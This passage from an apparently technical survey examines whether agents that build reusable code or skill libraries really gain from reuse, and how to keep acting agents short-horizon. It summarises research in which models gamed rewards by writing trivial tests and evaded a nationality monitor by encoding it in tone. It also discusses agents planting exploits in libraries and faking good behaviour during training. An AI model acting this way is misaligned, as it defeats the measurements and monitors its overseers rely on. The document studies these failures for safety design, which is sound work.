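Stopping LEGO-Prover early also gives its library less time to grow, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues extended the baseline's runs until they cost about as much as the full LEGO-Prover runs. With GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, the baseline did as well as LEGO-Prover or better throughout. They could not afford an equally long run with o3-mini.

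The more expensive models were tested on small subsets of the problems, the smallest with about a dozen. The full test, with GPT-4o-mini, may understate what the original system could do, because LEGO-Prover solved 25.8% of the problems, far below the 45.5% its developers had reported with GPT-3.5. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tested whether the wording of the prompts explained the gap and found no evidence that it did.

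The follow-up also looked for reuse without exact copying. For a lemma of $N$ words, let $d$ be the smallest number of its words that must be deleted or replaced for the lemma to appear in order within a proof. The score $d/N$ is 0 for an exact copy and 1 if nothing matches. Extra words in the proof don't count, since a lemma is normally only part of it.

By this measure, the lemmas that LEGO-Prover retrieved for a problem resembled its solution more closely than other lemmas did, but they were no more likely to resemble the solutions to two different problems. With GPT-4o-mini, 13 of 189 successful proofs contained a complete retrieved lemma, but no two contained the same one. LEGO-Prover thus seems to have written lemmas that helped with individual problems but were too specific to help with others.

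### TroVE without its library

The 2024 audit also covered TroVE. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues had no logs from the original experiments, so they reran the system on the same 3,201 competition mathematics questions. Its accuracy was within two percentage points of the published figures. They ignored import statements in the library because the model could have written them from memory.

Only 15 other functions remained, all in the libraries for counting, number theory and prealgebra. The other four subjects, including algebra, had none. Correct solutions reused `is_perfect_square` once and `is_prime` twice, a total of three successful reuses in 3,201 questions.

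Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then removed the prompt that offers the library to the model. They kept the total at 15 responses per question, with eight limited to primitives and seven allowed to write a new function. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, significantly in two. In number theory, it rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. It fell slightly in geometry, where the library had contained only import statements. Importing existing code may therefore help a little in some subjects, but they found no sign that TroVE's own functions did.

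In *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TROVE on MATH*, Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) tested the baseline with 15 samples per question. The published baseline had solved 12% of the questions. In the new runs, the baseline solved 14% with one sample per question, which suggests that the published baseline had also sampled only once. With 15 samples, the baseline solved 24%, compared with 22% for their rerun of TroVE.

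They also found and corrected a fault in TroVE's code. Its published description has a single vote among all 15 responses, but the code held two rounds of voting. It first picked a winner among the five responses to each prompt, then chose among the three winners. Suppose the right answer is 42 and the responses are as follows:

| Prompt | Responses |
|---|---|
| Use the library | 42, 42, 40, 40, 40 |
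| Write a function | 42, 42, 41, 41, 41 |
| Use only primitives | 42, 42, 45, 45, 45 |

In a single vote, 42 wins with six responses against three for each wrong answer. In two rounds, the winners of the first are 40, 41 and 45, so the right answer is gone before the second begins. Correcting the fault raised TroVE's accuracy from 22% to 25%. These are the results by subject, as percentages of questions solved:

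| Subject | Published baseline | Baseline, 15 samples | TroVE, rerun | TroVE, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 15 | 27 | 26 | 29 |
| Counting | 14 | 24 | 24 | 27 |
| Geometry | 6 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Intermediate algebra | 5 | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Number theory | 16 | 28 | 27 | 30 |
| Prealgebra | 21 | 33 | 29 | 32 |
| Precalculus | 10 | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| All questions | 12 | 24 | 22 | 25 |

In the equation above, A is 14%, B is 24% and D is 25%. Extra attempts account for ten of the eleven percentage points gained. Writing and reusing functions together account for the other one, and that one-point difference was not statistically significant.

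The voting fault may also explain why TroVE seemed to do better without its library in 2024. Without the library, it used two prompts instead of three, so each first-round vote had seven or eight responses instead of five, which made the vote more reliable. Corrected TroVE solves 30% of the number theory questions, about the same as the version without a library, so the library probably didn't lower accuracy on those questions, and it didn't measurably raise it.

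TroVE's largest lead, in precalculus, is about eight questions out of 156. The audit found no learned functions in that subject, so import statements or the variety of prompts are more likely explanations than library reuse.

Some evidence suggests that writing a function helps with the question at hand. Sesterhenn and colleagues compared the three prompts, counting a question as solved if any of a prompt's five responses was correct. The prompt for writing a new function did best, followed by the one for using only primitives and then the one for using the library. This test assumes perfect selection of the right response, which TroVE doesn't have. With perfect selection from all 15 responses, TroVE would solve 44% of the questions and the baseline 43%. Both figures are 19 points higher than with voting, so better selection could add far more than the library does.

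The comparison gave both methods the same number of model calls, which if anything favoured TroVE. A full run took 148 hours with TroVE and 84 with the baseline, partly because the baseline can request all 15 responses at once. The main limitation is that Sesterhenn and colleagues tested only the model used in the original experiments. Their preliminary results on three sets of questions about tables support the same conclusion.

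### Training on examples instead of building a library

LEGO-Prover and TroVE both add to their libraries while solving problems. LILO and ReGAL, which refactor past solutions in a separate step, face a different challenge. In *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, Li and Ellis (2024) trained a language model to write programs from examples without a library.

For LOGO drawings, Li and Ellis began with 200 training problems. They had a language model write many new programs in the style of the originals, and ran each one to produce its picture. They then trained DeepSeekCoder, an openly available model, to predict the program from the picture. At test time, they sampled many programs and kept one that reproduced the target. The model solved 90% of the test problems, more than either LILO or ReGAL.

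The systems used different amounts of compute and had different information. Li and Ellis's model worked from the picture alone, while LILO and ReGAL also had descriptions in English. But their model could check each program against the target picture, whereas ReGAL's acting agent wrote its program from the description without seeing the picture. Checking mattered a great deal because the model almost never succeeded on its first try and needed tens or hundreds of samples, which took a few minutes per problem on one graphics processor. The result shows that a library is not necessary for high scores on these drawings, but it doesn't show what LILO or ReGAL would achieve with as many samples.

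Training also worked less well on unfamiliar problems. When Li and Ellis trained the model on programs of up to 12 lines, it solved far fewer problems that needed longer programs. They then let it attempt a set of these long problems, added its successful programs to the training examples, and retrained it. This roughly tripled the number of long problems it solved, but it still failed on those unlike any it had solved before.

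That procedure resembles DreamCoder's cycle and also depends on early success. The system learns from its past solutions between rounds, but it stores what it learns in the model's weights instead of in named functions. A gain from one round to the next therefore does not by itself show that a system needs a library.

### Skills written by people and by models

Researchers have asked similar questions about written skills. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 87 professional tasks, such as estimating flood risk or analysing financial filings, each with skills written by people. It tested 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. The skills improved every combination and raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

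In three of these combinations, an agent also wrote its own skills. It studied a task and wrote instructions without solving it. A fresh copy of the agent then attempted the same task with those instructions. The percentages of tasks solved were:

| Agent | No skills | Skills written by the agent | Skills written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
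| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

The agents did worse with their own skills than with none, even though writing the skills took extra computation. Li and colleagues examined individual runs to find out why. In ten of twelve runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the second agent never opened the skills. With Claude Code, both stages took place in the same workspace, and writing skills sometimes used up the run before the second agent had produced an answer.

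Other skills contained errors presented as fact. One gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres, and the resulting mass was wrong by a factor of 1,000. This example is uncertain, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept millimetres as well. The clearest success was also not a case of reuse. The skill listed the faulty parts of an app and the items the test would check, so it would have been of little use on another task.

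This experiment tests whether writing instructions helps with the same task. It is weak evidence about consolidation, because the agents had no solved tasks to learn from and no later tasks on which to reuse the skills. The size of the effect also depends on the version of the benchmark. *SoK* (2026) reports that self-written skills lowered success by only 1.3 points on average in an earlier edition with seven combinations. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), the current set of 87 tasks shares only 79 with an earlier set of 86, and some of those 79 have changed. Scores from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

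The gain from human-written skills probably overstates their value on ordinary work, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance and tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. They also acknowledge that some of the gain could come from a longer prompt, since they didn't test irrelevant text of the same length. They screened out skills that contained answers, but the most helpful skills often specified details that the tests check, such as the exact format of a file.

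An average can also hide losses. Thirteen of the 87 tasks had lower success rates with human-written skills, sometimes because a skill recommended a complicated method when a simple one would do. *The Regression Tax* (2026) therefore counts gains and losses separately. If a library lets an agent solve 12 new tasks but makes it fail 10 that it used to solve, the net gain is only two, even though the library changed the outcome of 22 tasks. It is then worth finding the parts of the library that caused the 10 failures.

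Some results for model-written skills are much better. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), the main agent scored 85.2% on the 47 tasks covered by its own skills. Claude Code scored 75.5% with self-written skills, slightly less than with human-written ones. But one of the successful skills included the file format that the test for its task required, so these scores may partly reflect notes on particular tasks. The main agent took about 364,000 tokens to write a skill and about 499,000 to use it. If the agent uses the skill for only one task, writing it adds roughly 70% to the token count.

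*SkillCommit* (2026) has stronger evidence that skills can be general. It builds each skill from several cases and replays those cases to check each revision. In one example, a skill for deciding exemptions grew from two source cases to five. A small model gained an average of 26 percentage points from skills written by a larger model of the same family, and 21 from skills written by GPT-5.4. These gains are measured against a model with no skills, so we can't tell how much comes from reuse and how much from extra computation or the stronger model's knowledge.

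### Where reuse is more likely

The negative results come from problems that may offer little to reuse. After reading the competition mathematics questions, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tentatively concluded that the questions were too varied for a library of Python functions, and that standard libraries already covered most of what the questions had in common. The two systems that failed to reuse functions on these problems might do better on others. Neither system consolidates batches of finished solutions as DreamCoder, ReGAL and SpeedRunner do, so the audits are also weaker evidence about those three.

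Search programs provide firmer evidence of reuse. E.C. solved far more tasks than a search that tried the same number of programs without building a library. LILO's library nearly tripled the share of text-editing tasks that a plain search could solve. A small library adds more to these programs than to a language model because they start with only a few primitives, while the model has already learned many common functions from its training data. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suggest combining language models with an exact compression algorithm, as LILO does, or training models specifically to refactor code.

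Functions drawn from real examples also seem easier to reuse than functions a model invents in advance. *From Programs to Poses* (2025) tests this on programs that describe the layout of furnished rooms. It compares a library drawn from example rooms with one of the same size that a language model proposed from a description of the task. On a different collection of rooms, programs used an average of 2.53 functions from the first library and 0.34 from the second. This supports building the library after solving tasks, but the test involved reconstructing known rooms, so it doesn't show that reuse raised success rates. Librarian's functions averaged about five uses each, and SpeedRunner's regularly call one another, but that doesn't show that reuse raised success rates either.

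The clearest positive result at matched budgets concerns large software projects. *Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (2026) presents a system called LEGO, which is unrelated to LEGO-Prover. It compares the system with and without its library on 522 tasks, with the same limit on attempts:

| Attempts allowed | Score without library | Cost per task | Score with library | Cost per task |
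|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.217 | $0.86 | 0.395 | $1.13 |
| 2 | 0.242 | $1.05 | 0.441 | $1.38 |
| 3 | 0.279 | $1.21 | 0.466 | $1.61 |
| 4 | 0.307 | $1.36 | 0.507 | $1.82 |

One attempt with the library scored higher than four without it and cost less. With eight attempts each, the version with the library still led by 0.206, so extra attempts can't explain the difference within this range. The experiment compares versions B and D, which doesn't fully separate reuse from other effects of having a library. The paper also leaves open whether reuse changes how the system searches for a solution.

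In robotics, *SEAR* (2026) similarly compares an agent that inherits a library from earlier tasks with two alternatives that have no library, one full-length run and the best of three shorter runs. All three have the same development time for the current task, which separates the value of the library from that of starting again several times. But this time excludes the experience that went into building the library, so even a clear lead would not show how many tasks it takes to make up for the effort of building it.

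## Whether the acting agent stays short-horizon

Separating task-solving from library-building keeps the acting agent short-horizon only if rewards from later tasks don't affect how designers train the agent or choose between versions of it.

### The condition

In episode $t$, the agent receives a task $x_t$ and a library $L_t$, and earns a reward $r_t$. The arrangement has two rules:

$$\pi_t = \underset{\pi}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_t \mid \pi, x_t, L_t\big], \qquad\qquad L_{t+1} = g(L_t, H_t)$$

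Here $\pi$ is the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance events. The function $g$ is the consolidation step and $H_t$ is the record of past episodes, as in SpeedRunner. The agent's code becomes part of that record, so its choices affect $L_{t+1}$ and, through it, every later reward, but the rule on the left includes none of those later rewards.

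Real training may let some later reward through. The credit the agent receives for its behaviour in episode $t$ can then be written as

$$C_t = r_t + \sum_{k \ge 1} w_k\, r_{t+k}$$

where $w_k$ is the share of the reward from $k$ episodes later that counts towards it. The agent is short-horizon if every $w_k$ is zero. It can still learn from the reward in episode $t+1$, as long as that reward credits only what it did in that episode. The same condition applies when designers compare several versions of an agent and keep the best.

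DreamCoder's acting agent stays short-horizon even though it is trained between tasks. Its network learns from program scores that don't depend on future tasks, so it isn't rewarded for improving the next library.

### A worked example

Suppose one-off code scores 1.0 on the current task. General code scores 0.9, because the agent spends some effort on parameters and extra cases, but it raises the score on each of ten later tasks by 0.05. A consolidation step could extract the same function from the one-off code, with a penalty of 0.2.

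| | Current task | Gain on ten later tasks | Cost of consolidation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off code, no consolidation | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| General code written by the agent | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.4 |
| One-off code, then consolidation | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 |

An agent scored only on the current task picks one-off code, which scores 1.0, over general code, which scores 0.9. An agent also credited with later tasks picks general code, which then scores 1.4, compared with 1.0 for one-off code. With a consolidation step, the whole system scores 1.3, but the agent scored only on the current task still picks one-off code because its own score is still 1.0.

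A small share of the later gain is enough to change that choice. If the agent receives a share $w$, general code earns it 0.9 + 0.5$w$, which exceeds 1.0 once $w$ is above 0.2.

The system in this example does slightly worse with separate jobs than with an agent that plans ahead, but only because the function turned out to be useful. An agent that can't tell which functions later tasks will need loses 0.1 in every episode by writing general code. Suppose that one function in four is reused ten times. Over four episodes, the agent's general code gains 0.5 and loses 0.4, a net gain of 0.1. A consolidation step that waits until it is clear which function is needed gains 0.5 and loses 0.2, a net gain of 0.3. With these numbers, separate jobs do better whenever fewer than half the functions are reused, assuming that the consolidation step picks the right ones.

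### Rewarding an agent for later reuse

Some designers break the condition on purpose. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, present SAGE, which trains an agent on pairs of similar tasks. The agent writes functions while it solves the first task and can call them in the second. Its rewards are

$$R^1 = r^1 + \mathbf{1}[r^1 = 1]\,\mathbf{1}[r^2 = 1]\,u, \qquad\qquad R^2 = r^2 + \mathbf{1}[r^2 = 1]\,u$$

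where $r^1$ and $r^2$ are the ordinary scores on the two tasks, and $u$ is 1 if the second solution uses a function from the first and 0 otherwise. As in TeleTune's score, a bold 1 equals 1 only if the statement in brackets is true. If the agent solves both tasks without sharing a function, each reward is 1. If it solves both and the second solution reuses a function, each is 2.

Successful reuse therefore adds as much reward to the agent's behaviour in the first task as solving that task does. Suppose writing general code lowers the chance of solving the first task from 100% to 90%. If the chance of successful reuse after solving it is $p$, the expected reward is 0.9(1 + $p$), which exceeds 1 when $p$ is above 1/9. Training this way gives the agent a strong incentive to write code for the library.

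Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on AppWorld, which groups tasks in simulated apps into scenarios of three similar tasks. SAGE solved 72.0% of tasks in the standard test, and all three tasks in 60.7% of scenarios. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning without a library reached 69.2% and 51.8%. SAGE also used fewer steps (12.1 on average, compared with 16.4) and less than half as many tokens. The two agents differ in reward, action format and whether they have a library, so the comparison doesn't show how much the credit for later reuse contributed. The comparison also doesn't include an agent trained only on its current task whose library comes from a separate consolidation step.

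The same paper gives two reasons against writing functions after the task is over. The extra work lengthens the text the model must process, and the difference between solving tasks and writing functions may make learning less effective. Both reasons apply to a single model that does both jobs in one continuous context. A consolidation step with its own context, such as SpeedRunner's coding agent, avoids the first problem, and the second matters only if designers train one model for both jobs.

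### Choosing agents by later results

Later reward can also influence an agent through selection, even when its training counts only the current reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners whose behaviour changes the inputs they receive later. They call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, and *revealed* if the learning method would find and reinforce it. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. In a system with a library, the incentive to write reusable code is usually present, and designers who want a short-horizon agent have to keep it hidden or remove it.

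One of their tests is a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current move's reward and subtracts 1 from the next move's. An agent that cares only about the current reward should therefore defect, even though constant defection earns −0.5 per move and constant cooperation earns 0. Like writing general code, cooperating gives up some reward now for more later.

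Krueger and colleagues trained agents with zero weight on future rewards. With a basic learning algorithm, the agents almost always learned to defect, as intended. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. The agents now often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. The reward had not changed, but agents that had cooperated earlier were earning more when the training compared them.

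Agents could also fail to stay short-horizon without this selection. In another experiment, the agents used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, again with no weight on future rewards. In three of five runs, they kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. An agent that tends to repeat its last move mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns it 0, and defects after defecting, which earns it −0.5. Its estimate of each move's value therefore includes the effect of the previous move.

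Both problems could arise with libraries. In the worked example, suppose one version of the agent always writes one-off code and another always writes general code. Each has its own library, with no consolidation step. After ten episodes, the one-off version earns 1.0 per task. The general version earns 1.4, with 0.9 from its current code and 0.05 from each of the last ten functions. A designer who compares their scores on a single task will keep the general version, even though that score contains no reward from later episodes. If both versions use the same library, the one-off version scores 0.1 higher.

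A good consolidation step can remove the incentive as well as hide it. If the step extracts equally useful functions from one-off code, the one-off version with its own library earns 1.5 per task, and selection favours it over the general version, which earns 1.4. For this to hold, the step needs to recover only a little more than 80% of the later gain. If it recovers less, selection favours agents that do part of the consolidation themselves, perhaps by writing code that is easy to extract functions from.

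Krueger and colleagues tested a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another agent benefits from its investments. In the simple tests, this reduced cooperation almost to the level without selection, although small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in a simulated news service, where a recommender could raise its accuracy by changing which users stayed and what interested them. Swapping libraries between agents would apply the same idea, but the news result suggests it may be unreliable in more complicated settings.

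### Training one model for both jobs

When a single model solves tasks and writes the library, training for one job changes the weights it uses for the other. In *Evolving-RL* (2026), one set of weights serves as both a *solver*, which attempts tasks, and an *extractor*, which turns a finished attempt into a written skill. The system then looks up related tasks and has the solver attempt them with the new skill. Training uses the extractor's output and the solver's attempts together. *Skill1* (2026) trains one policy to choose skills as well as use and write them, with task success as the single objective.

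Even if such a system scores the two roles separately, a model that learns to favour reusable procedures as an extractor may also start writing them as a solver. The solver's behaviour could then shift towards later tasks even if its $w_k$ were zero. Using separate model weights for each role would prevent this particular spillover, but would require maintaining two models.

*EASE* (2026) is closer to the arrangement in the worked example. It trains a *curator*, which adds, changes and deletes skills, and freezes the models that carry out the tasks. The curator receives credit for edits that have an observable effect on later tasks, so only the curator, which maintains the library, receives the long-horizon reward. One curator serves several acting models and adapts its edits to how each behaves, which suggests that an acting model need not change its style to suit the library. *SkillOS*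 (2026) also trains a curator, which mostly added new skills early in training and refined existing ones more often later.

The acting agent can also stay short-horizon while it is being trained. *SkillDuet* (2026) updates the agent's weights and its shared skills during the same training run, but the procedures that extract and combine skills stay fixed. The agent makes eight attempts at each task with the same shared skills. Comparing these attempts is safer than comparing agents that have built different libraries, because no attempt has the advantage of a better library.

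### Frozen models and their prompts

Most systems built on language models keep the acting agent's weights frozen, so reward from the loop can't shape its incentives. These systems therefore show that an agent can benefit from a growing library without training for later tasks, but not whether it would stay short-horizon if designers trained it inside the loop.

A prompt can make a frozen model work toward later tasks without any reward for doing so. If GPT-4 follows Voyager's instruction to write generic functions, it may give up some performance on the current task to improve the library, as an agent with a longer horizon would. Keeping the agent short-horizon therefore requires a condition on its instructions as well as its rewards. A designer who wants the agent to focus on its current task should give it the available functions but not ask it to write code for later extraction.

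Human developers can also reintroduce selection through their choice of prompt. If they try several prompts for the acting agent and keep the one with the best results after 200 episodes, they may end up with one that encourages reusable code, even if it never mentions the library. They could avoid this by comparing prompts on the same fixed library.

There appears to be no direct test of whether an agent trained only on its current score starts writing code with the library in mind. Such a test could train two copies of an agent on the same tasks and rewards, build a library from only one copy's code, and give that library to both. If the copy that supplies the code began writing more general functions than the other, something other than the current reward would be influencing it. A second comparison could add selection between agents with separate libraries, since Krueger and colleagues'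 results suggest that such selection is more likely to cause problems.

### Foresight from an overseer

An agent can have a short horizon and still receive a reward for work that will be useful later, if someone else judges that usefulness in advance. This is the idea behind *MONA*, which trains an agent to maximize

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's approval, based on a judgement of how much the action will help later. In the worked example, an overseer who expects ten later uses could add 0.5 for general code. The agent would then choose it, 1.4 against 1.0, although no reward from a later task had reached it. If the overseer saw less than 0.1 of later value, the agent would stay with one-off code.

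The source of the foresight matters because an agent rewarded for actual later results may find ways to achieve them that the overseer would reject. *MONA* proves that, under its assumptions, an agent trained on immediate reward and the overseer's approval has an incentive to influence the current state, that reward and that approval, but not later states or rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to influence all of them. If a whole episode counts as one step, the next library is a later state, so the agent would have no incentive to plant something in it, such as a function that exploits a weakness in the scoring of future tasks.

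The experiments tested the method on shorter sequences of steps. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The reward for the tests measured whether they were correct, but not whether they checked the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better, held-out tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

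In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its rewrites. The model described one Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but described the same finances as a cause for concern when the researchers changed only the nationality to English. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions.

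In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with a trial run, in which a frozen copy of the decision-maker finished the task and its result was used as the approval. The model again learned to encode nationality in its tone, and the frozen decision-maker responded to it. Freezing the later stage therefore didn't remove the incentive to influence it. By the same reasoning, if designers scored an acting agent by running a frozen consolidation step and testing the new library, they could teach the agent to put useful hints for later tasks into its code and comments.

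Designers who want some foresight have to base it on a prediction. For example, a reviewer could judge from the code alone whether a function is likely to be useful elsewhere. Waiting to see whether later solutions use the function, as SAGE does, turns approval back into ordinary reinforcement learning across tasks. Predictions will sometimes be wrong, but *MONA* found that in a small grid world even quite inaccurate foresight could be enough for good behaviour if the researchers chose a suitable horizon.

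Even if credit is limited to one episode, an agent trained on whole-episode results would also still have a reason to learn the test-writing and loan tricks, since both took place within a single episode. An agent might also hard-code the expected answers to a test, which MONA cannot prevent because it takes only one step. If several solutions contained the same trick, a consolidation step might treat it as shared code and pass it on to later tasks, even though the acting agent hadn't planned this.

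### Objections to short-horizon training

A short training horizon doesn't guarantee that the trained model will think only about the short term. *MONA* acknowledges this and cites Richard Ngo, who in 2020 questioned the value of short-sighted optimization and warned that a model might learn to optimize for its own ends while it works. A language model may also already have habits from earlier training, including training on long projects. Defenders of short-horizon training generally accept this point, but argue that long-term plans are less likely because the training doesn't reward them.

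A more technical objection is that approval and ordinary reward can call for the same behaviour. For any approval function $M(s, a)$, which scores an action $a$ in a state $s$, there is a reward function that makes the same actions best for an agent with a long horizon:

$$R(s, a, s') = M(s, a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s', a')$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is an action available there, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the weight on future rewards. In the worked example, $\gamma$ is 1, and the overseer's approval is 1.4 for general code and 1.0 for one-off code. If approval afterwards counts only the extra value still to come, the highest later approval is 0.5 after general code and 0 after one-off code. Subtracting these from the first approvals gives rewards of 0.9 for general code and 1.0 for one-off code, which are their scores on the current task. An agent that predicts perfect approval may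 therefore need the same knowledge of later tasks as an agent that pursues later reward directly.

Reward functions and overseer approval fail in different ways. If a reward function mistakenly values some later outcome, a long-horizon agent has a reason to seek that outcome by any route that works. If the agent is trained on approval instead, each step towards that outcome has to look good to the overseer. This protection weakens if the overseer approves whatever seems likely to lead to high scores, since a persuasive agent could then win approval for every step of a bad plan. MONA's agents have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action, but not to prepare to mislead the overseer later.

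Critics also object that the overseer must judge an action before its results are known. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts at first thought was a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, and *MONA* accepts that its method would have great difficulty producing such a move. The paper recommends the method for future systems whose plans people can no longer check, not for current ones.

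These last two objections are weaker when the acting agent receives no approval for future usefulness. Its reward is only the current score, so it doesn't need to predict an overseer's view of later tasks. The consolidation step makes those difficult predictions instead, with many solutions to compare. The next section examines that step's objective.

Carlsmith gives a reason to prefer this version in a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power. He argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes goals that extend beyond the training episode more likely, even when the training uses short episodes designed to produce long-term optimization. On this view, rewarding an agent for foresight in short episodes carries some of the same risk as rewarding it for later results. An acting agent with no reward for helping the library would avoid that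 source of risk.

### Development as a separate service

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues more broadly for separating the development of AI systems from the tasks they perform. In his example of a translation system, each job ends when the translation is complete. Improving the system is a different job, which can use far more data, time and computation than any one translation, and the translator doesn't need to contain the machinery that improves it.

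In Drexler's account, improvement belongs to the system as a whole and not to any agent within it. Developers can pool the experience of many deployed systems, as when millions of miles driven by different cars help train the next version of a self-driving system. They can also test a stable product before releasing it. He argues that even a highly intelligent system optimized for bounded tasks need not seek self-preservation or more resources, because its tasks don't depend on the indefinite future. Development can also consist of bounded tasks.

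A consolidation step fits this description closely. The main difference is the pace of change. SpeedRunner revises its library every ten episodes, so a safety test of the agent with one version provides little evidence of how it will behave with the next. To keep the benefit of testing that Drexler describes, designers would have to test each new library, or at least the functions that changed, before the agent uses it.

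Drexler describes how AI development could be organized, but he doesn't establish that every system organized this way will remain free of long-term strategies. One of his open research questions is under what conditions evolutionary pressure could produce harmful strategic behaviour in systems that were not designed as agents. Krueger and colleagues' experiments show a small version of that pressure. Separating the jobs lets designers control which rewards reach the acting agent, but they still have to use that control when they select new versions.

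### Incentive and reach

An agent's incentives determine which results it works towards. Its *reach*, meaning how much it can change with one decision, depends on the functions in its library. The library can greatly extend the agent's reach without changing its incentives.

In SpeedRunner, a single function call can expand into a long sequence of basic actions. If each function in a chain of eight calls the next one twice, and the last performs two basic actions, one call to the first function runs 256 actions, about an eighth of what Crafter allows in an episode. Huang and colleagues also had to stop any episode that ran for more than 30 minutes, partly because a generated function could loop forever.

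Reusable functions can weaken methods that limit an agent's horizon to a number of steps. *MONA* defines a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response it can act on, so a function that runs hundreds of actions before returning control counts as one step. An agent limited to a single step could then carry out a plan that used to take hundreds, even though the stated limit is the same.

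*MONA* advises designers to make each step no larger than they can evaluate accurately, and small enough that one step can't cause unacceptable harm. As a library grows, designers would have to apply this advice to its functions as well as to the agent. They could limit how many actions a function may perform before it returns control, or require approval before it does anything irreversible. An unlimited travel function in Crafter may waste an episode, but a function that refunds every matching order in a business system could cause serious damage in one call, even if the agent was only trying to finish its current task.

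## What the consolidation step optimizes and what it cannot recover

If an acting agent optimizes only its current score, the consolidation step has to prepare for later tasks. The rule for keeping library edits determines how far ahead that preparation extends.

### Three kinds of objective

Suppose ten solved date questions all ask for the date one year earlier, but many later questions will use other gaps. A step that minimizes description length would choose a function fixed at one year, because a call to it is shorter than a call to `date_before`. A step that tests candidates on held-out questions would accept the same function unless those questions include other gaps. A step trained on the results of later tasks may have learned from other series of questions that gaps usually change, and could add a parameter for the gap immediately.

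| Objective | What decides whether an edit stays | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | The length of the library and past solutions | E.C., DreamCoder, Stitch, babble, ReLay |
| Validation | Results on tests, replays or held-out records | ReGAL, ASI, TeleTune |
| Future success, by instruction | A model's judgement, guided by a prompt about later tasks | SpeedRunner, SkillForge |
| Future success, by training | A model whose training rewarded later results | *SkillOS*, *EASE* |

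The compression score depends only on a fixed set of solutions, so it does not account for future tasks. TroVE's trimming rule doesn't either, since it counts only past uses.

Validation can measure whether an edit works beyond the cases that prompted it, though it doesn't involve planning either. ASI validates a function by replaying the task it came from, whereas TeleTune scores its edits on separate records. Chen and colleagues point out that even separate records have a limit, because changing the library can't produce new outcomes for activity that has already happened. For example, if better guidance would have led to a different screen, that screen isn't in the log.

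A model instructed to help with later tasks has to guess what will be useful. *SkillForge* (2026) prompts the model for new skills that agents can call in future attempts. Huang and colleagues likewise ask SpeedRunner's coding agent to improve future performance, and they don't test its edits before the next batch of tasks. A poor guess therefore affects at least one batch before the coding agent can examine the results and correct it. The model may plan ahead in such a system, but its training does not depend on how well the plan works.

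Some systems combine objectives. Librarian uses tests to reject refactorings and description length to choose among the rest. Voyager prompts its model to write reusable functions but checks them only on the current task. When Zhang and colleagues trained SkillComposer's *improve* operation, they kept a revised skill as an example only if it raised the average pass rate on its source task and a target task, which sometimes differed from the source. This favours skills that carry over to another task, but it measures only an immediate effect, not the effect on a series of tasks.

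### Curators trained on later results

*SkillOS* trains its curator on groups of related tasks. The library starts empty, a frozen agent attempts the tasks in order, and the curator edits the library after each one. The whole series of edits receives the reward

$$r = r^{\text{task}} + r^{\text{valid}} + 0.1\, r^{\text{quality}} + 0.05\, r^{\text{concise}}$$

Here $r^{\text{task}}$ is the share of tasks the agent solves, excluding the first, which it attempts without any skills. $r^{\text{valid}}$ is the share of the curator's editing commands that run successfully. Another language model scores the quality of the skills, and the last term rewards a short library. In a group of five tasks, solving one more adds 0.25 to the reward, while raising the quality score from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.05. So once the curator has learned to issue valid commands, most of its reward depends on whether the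 agent solves the later tasks.

In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, an agent based on an 8-billion-parameter model solved 47.9% of tasks with no library, 53.1% with an untrained curator and 61.2% with a trained one. Training the curator on random sequences of tasks instead of related groups reduced the last figure to 57.3%. About half the benefit of training therefore seems to depend on feedback on how edits affect related tasks. This estimate is rough because the trained curator's results had a standard deviation of 4.6 points over three runs.

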